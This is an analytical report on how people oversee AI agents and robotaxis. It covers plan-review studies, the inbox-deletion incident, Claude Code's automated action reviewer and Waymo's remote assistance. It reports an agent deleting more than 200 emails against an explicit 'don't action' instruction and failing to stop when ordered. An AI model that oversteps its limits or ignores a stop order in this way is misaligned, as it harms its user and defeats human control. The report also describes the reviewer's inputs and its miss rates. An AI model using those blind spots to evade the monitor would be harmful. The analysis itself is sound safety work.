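*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the best-known experiment on plan review, though it used GPT-3.5, which is now long obsolete. It studied 248 people aged 18 to 50, recruited online through Prolific. They were not selected for technical training, but on average they rated their experience with language models at 3.6 out of 5. The simulated tasks were everyday ones, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill.

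Of the four groups of participants, one could edit the agent's plan, one could correct its actions one at a time, one could do both and one could do neither. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. The edited scores in the table are the averages of the two groups that could edit plans.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Correct result, agent alone | Correct result, person edits plan and checks actions |
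|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. Three of them already had the top score, so edits could only lower it, but people also failed to improve two of the three flawed plans. They did improve the plan for the currency task, which originally put two trades into one step. The agent carried out only one of the trades, and some participants fixed this by splitting the step. The rigid format, which required one action per step, may also have caused some of the decline.

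The larger problem was that people didn't notice the errors. Of those who saw a flawed plan but couldn't edit it, between 79 and 97 per cent said they trusted it. Checking actions helped in the trip task, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary. Across all six tasks, the agent alone got 54 per cent right, and people who edited plans and checked actions got 56 per cent, a negligible difference. The analysis left out four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, although a safety study would need to include them.

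Newer agents write better plans, and people now seem to change them less. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a spreadsheet agent with and without a plan mode. The participants used spreadsheets regularly and knew how to use formulas, and a third worked in technology. Only ten changed the first plan they saw, two of them by editing it directly. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without planning.

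The participants answered 88 of the 99 questions the agent asked before writing its plans. These answers supplied 44 per cent of all the requirements they gave in plan mode. A budget agent that asks about sources of income gets information it couldn't have guessed. If it presents a finished plan instead, the user has to notice that a source is missing. Some people also skip the plan. When *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) examined how 12 people reviewed AI-written text, five went mainly to the draft and four read the plan first.

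Felder and colleagues built a tool to make agents' plans easier to question. It marks which assumptions the agent has evidence for, highlights important decisions and lets the user comment on any part. Sixteen people with professional programming experience compared it with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, using models from 2026. With the tool, they commented more on what the software should do and how to test it. They felt more in control but spent longer reviewing.

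Neither of these newer studies planted a dangerous step in a plan, so they don't show whether people notice danger more often in plans than in commands.

Approving a good plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that an agent had explained the requirements correctly and then left them out. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by coding agents, which found that the agents often departed from their plans and that a poor plan was worse than none. Approving the plan therefore can't replace checking the agent's actions.

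### The inbox that an instruction did not protect

In February 2026, the safety researcher Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email account. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but this time it deleted more than 200 emails without her approval. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop by instant message. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. The story comes from her own posts.

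Yue works on AI safety, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain what happened. Her instruction was only text, and nothing outside the model prevented it from deleting messages. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports of agents failing to follow instructions. In 28 of them, the harness had lost the instruction when it condensed a long session to fit the model's limited working memory. The same thing may have happened here, since a large inbox fills that memory much faster than a small test inbox. A better model might follow instructions more reliably, but that wouldn't help when the harness has lost the instruction.

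An enforced limit works whether or not it is still in the model's context. The agent could have had permission to read Yue's messages but not delete them, or the harness could have held every deletion until she clicked a button to approve it. An emergency stop should cut off the agent's tools, because a "stop" message is just another instruction that the model may not follow.

### The case for automated review

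An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and it lets an agent work for hours without interrupting anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one in Claude Code. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse. The reviewer checks almost everything else in two stages. A fast model first gives a yes-or-no answer, blocking the action when in doubt. If the answer is no, a second check reasons through the case more carefully.

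The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. The reviewer also doesn't see the web pages and files that the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to manual approval.

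An early version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

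Anthropic concedes that switching to automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. An agent that runs longer also has more chances to do something dangerous. But in the experiment with testers, people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated reviewer did. At those rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions under automated review before the user was worse off. That margin would be much smaller for a careful user, or for dangers that are harder to spot than the planted commands.

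### The case for keeping people in the decision

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make the opposite case in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that only the user knows what the user meant. If someone asks an agent to "fix this bug", the request leaves out which risks they would accept, and even a perfect model can't recover that information from it. A model that reviews another model may also be vulnerable to the same attacks. An explicit rule, such as allowing the agent to read only one folder, doesn't require guessing what the user meant. They also found that, as of April 2026, all 21 deployed systems they examined relied on people for some part of their security.

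The argument from industry practice has weakened since then, because Anthropic made automated review the default in August. But its system still uses the user's own rules and can hand decisions back to the user. There is also some evidence against the worry about attacks. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude Code with hidden instructions, and none succeeded under automated review. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test shows little about what the reviewer added.

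The argument about intent is stronger, and the early reviewer's misses support it, since the reviewer's most common error was misjudging what the user had agreed to. But a user who knows what they want may still not know what a command will do. Wang and colleagues accept that constant approval turns people into "OK-button machines". They want to change how people are involved by asking them less often and settling ambiguities before work starts.

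This suggests letting software work out what a command would do and asking people what they want. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that software block clear violations and send people only the cases it can't decide. This arrangement might suit laypeople, who can say whether an auditor should see raw invoices even if they can't read a script. But the questions would have to state the problem plainly, which the prompts in Yan's experiment did not do. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves, which does little to help those who can't read the commands.

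## Remote assistance for robotaxis

Judging a shell command takes technical knowledge, but almost any driver can say which lane a row of traffic cones closes. Robotaxi companies rely on people to answer such questions through remote assistance, in which a driverless car sends a question to a distant worker but does all the driving itself. The answer is a high-level command because it can determine how the car gets past an obstacle. This kind of steering is already in everyday use. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US cities by February 2026.

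In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, explained how a 2023 industry guideline defines the worker's role. The worker may give information or advice, and the automated system decides whether and how to act on it. Waymo and five other companies also answered the senator's questions.

### From the car's question to the worker's answer

In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaching roadworks can't tell which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends a request for help. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a car may also request help as a backup when it could confidently proceed. Nobody has been watching the car before the request. Software passes the request to an available worker who is certified for that type of question.

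The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. For the simplest requests, the worker says whether the car is occupied or clean. In traffic, the worker can mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. Waymo's cars don't normally drive onto private driveways, but on one blocked, narrow street a worker's guidance helped a car do so to make extra room for a truck.

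While it waits, the car keeps making its own decisions based on its sensor data. An answer takes seconds on average, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. If the worker answers, the car can follow the advice right away, follow it later or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into that path. The car may also stop, and if it can't get going again, a roadside crew collects it.

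Since the cars resolve most questions themselves, the ones that reach workers are probably the hardest for the cars to interpret. A car can check a proposed path against a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less information for checking a worker's answer about something it failed to understand.

### How it differs from remote driving

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car, and so needs to see the road with almost no delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 35 mph, a car travels almost 5 metres in that time. Delay matters less in remote assistance because the car brakes for itself, but a worker could still give an answer based on an outdated image. Neither research nor a federal standard has established how much delay is safe for remote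 assistance.

Some companies have tools that come close to remote driving. Waymo's most senior workers can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used this outside training. Tesla's workers can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

Without remote driving, someone may have to move the car in person. During a shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got into a Waymo car to move it out of the way. The officer, who was in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

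### Seventy workers for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly 43 cars per worker, though some of the cars will have been parked or charging. Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential. The fleet has grown since then. In June, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall after Waymo's cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites.

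All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often workers step in. For Waymo, the staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on that rate. Seventy workers on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, or 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 rides. That is enough time for ten ten-second answers per ride, but the figures are equally consistent with one answer every ten rides and workers who are idle most of the time.

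The companies' letters and their later replies to the senator's office give more detail on locations and delays.

| Company | Location of workers | One-way delay | Direct control of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | None |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | None |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | None |
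| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | 2 mph onto a shoulder, never used outside training |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | None |

Waymo is the only one of these companies with workers overseas, and about half of its workers are in the Philippines. Their connection is a tenth of a second slower than that of the US workers, and Markey's office objects to this. The extra delay probably matters little, because a worker needs seconds to study the scene and reply. The workers' knowledge of American roads could matter more.

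### What the workers are trained to do

Waymo screens and trains its workers for their task, so they are not novices. They need a driving licence and at least five years with a clean driving record, and they must pass tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Training includes lectures, watching experienced workers and practising on recordings of real events. Workers must pass a separate test for each type of request before answering live ones, and they recertify every six months. A worker who makes a mistake loses certification until they retrain. Waymo measures workers' accuracy and speed, and pressure to be fast could make them less careful.

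Waymo's listed requirements for these workers don't include machine learning, so they may well be non-experts in that sense. Those in the Philippines hold a local driving licence and learn US road rules in training. Markey's office argues that this is no substitute for passing an American driving test. The difference could matter for rules that vary between countries, such as when to stop for a school bus. A senior team based entirely in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and the police.

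Waymo's operation therefore shows how well selected and trained workers can answer a narrow set of questions, but it is weak evidence of how well passengers or passers-by would.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, pieced together what happened from video. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

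1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

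Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The car stopped and requested help at the right moment. Detecting its own uncertainty is the hard part for a system that has to decide when it needs a person. The car then started moving again because a remote assistant gave it a single wrong answer.

The NTSB has not said why the worker answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither looks likely, because the worker was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a typical delay of a fraction of a second would not hide signals that stayed on throughout. The worker may have had a poor view of the bus or misread the question.

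### What could have caught the error

The prompt asked in a single question whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A worker who thought either part was false would have answered no. Separate questions would have shown what the worker got wrong, and an option such as "can't tell" would have given an unsure worker a safe answer.

The prompt could also have stated the consequence: "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus." In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompts led volunteers to approve fewer unsafe requests. But they were judging an agent's digital actions, so the effect could be smaller for a trained worker looking at a street.

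A mistaken "no" is also much more dangerous than a mistaken "yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road rather than making it wait a little longer. Waymo could therefore act on "yes" at once but require a second worker to confirm "no". However, both workers would see the same video, so anything that misled the first might also mislead the second.

A safety filter could reject the answer whenever the car's cameras detected an extended stop arm. But the car may have asked for help because it couldn't identify the signals, in which case the filter would have failed too. A more cautious rule would keep the car stopped for as long as it was uncertain, but the car would then sometimes block traffic beside a bus that was only parked.

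### Other school bus violations

An earlier series of violations came from a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses. Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus then incorrectly determined that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. Its explanation does not involve remote workers.

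Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but the school bus violations continued. By January, Austin's school district had counted about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix and that their causes have not yet been determined. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

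The software fault accounts for the early citations, and a worker's wrong answer contributed to the violation on 12 January. The causes of the other later incidents are unknown. If the corrected software makes cars wait and ask for help more often, workers' wrong answers could explain a larger share of the later violations than of the earlier ones. Neither Waymo nor the regulators have published the figures needed to check this.

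The NTSB is also examining a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added one from 25 March. The NTSB's account of the 12 January case was still preliminary in September 2026, and it does not appear to have published further findings since. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation opened in January 2026, so that would mean 2027 at the earliest.

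### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo's overall crash record is good. In its letter to the senator, the company said that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That figure dates from February 2026, when Waymo was driving four million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would have driven more than another 127 million miles by December. In October, *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) described the record as improving, but with caveats.

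The 90 per cent figure compares the cars and their remote workers together with human drivers. Measuring the workers' contribution would require comparing the same cars with and without them. Without the workers, the cars would probably stand still more often, which could prevent some accidents but leave cars stranded in dangerous places. The school bus violations don't isolate the workers' effect either, because nobody has published how often a worker's correct answer kept a car safely in place. An illegal pass that hits nobody, like the one in Austin, also doesn't count as a crash.

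Many crashes may have little to do with remote workers, since Waymo does not rely on them to avoid collisions. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still struck a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

It would be more informative to know how often workers answer wrongly and how often the car acts on a wrong answer. Waymo logs every interaction and checks workers for correctness, so it should have at least an estimate of the workers' error rate. But that rate means little without the number of answers. If workers answered one question for every ten rides and were right 99.9 per cent of the time, they would still give about 40 wrong answers a week. Waymo also declined to describe any crashes or near-misses to which remote assistance had contributed,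 saying this was confidential business information. Motional said it had had none.

### Advice or control

Waymo says its cars make the driving decisions, with advice from remote workers. It designs the cars to refuse unsafe path suggestions and checks that they do so before each software release. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it follows the industry guideline. The audit covered training, how the work is carried out and whether it counts as assistance or driving. Waymo doesn't report measuring how often workers' answers were right.

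Waymo compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, objects that a person who phones a friend remains accountable for what they do next, but a machine can't be held accountable. If the worker only advises and the software only follows its design, neither may end up responsible for a mistake. Koopman argues that anyone who influences what the car does has a safety role, whether or not they touch the controls. The Austin case also leads Markey's office to doubt that the cars ignore dangerous advice.

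In Austin, the car did the driving, as Waymo says, but the remote assistant's answer seems to have determined whether it passed the bus. The car would presumably have braked if it had detected a child in its path. However, its ability to reject an answer protects people only when it has independent evidence that the answer is wrong, and it had sent the question because its own evidence was inconclusive.

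According to Koopman, remote help requires the car to notice the unusual situation, reduce the risk and call for help. A skilled worker must then be available, understand the scene and have the authority to act. In Austin, the car stopped and called, and a worker responded, so the failure seems to have been in understanding the scene. Koopman would hold remote workers and their employers accountable wherever a human operator would be, but only to the extent that they could have avoided contributing to the harm. In the Austin case, that would depend on what the worker could see and which answers the software offered. The NTSB has not yet reported either of these.
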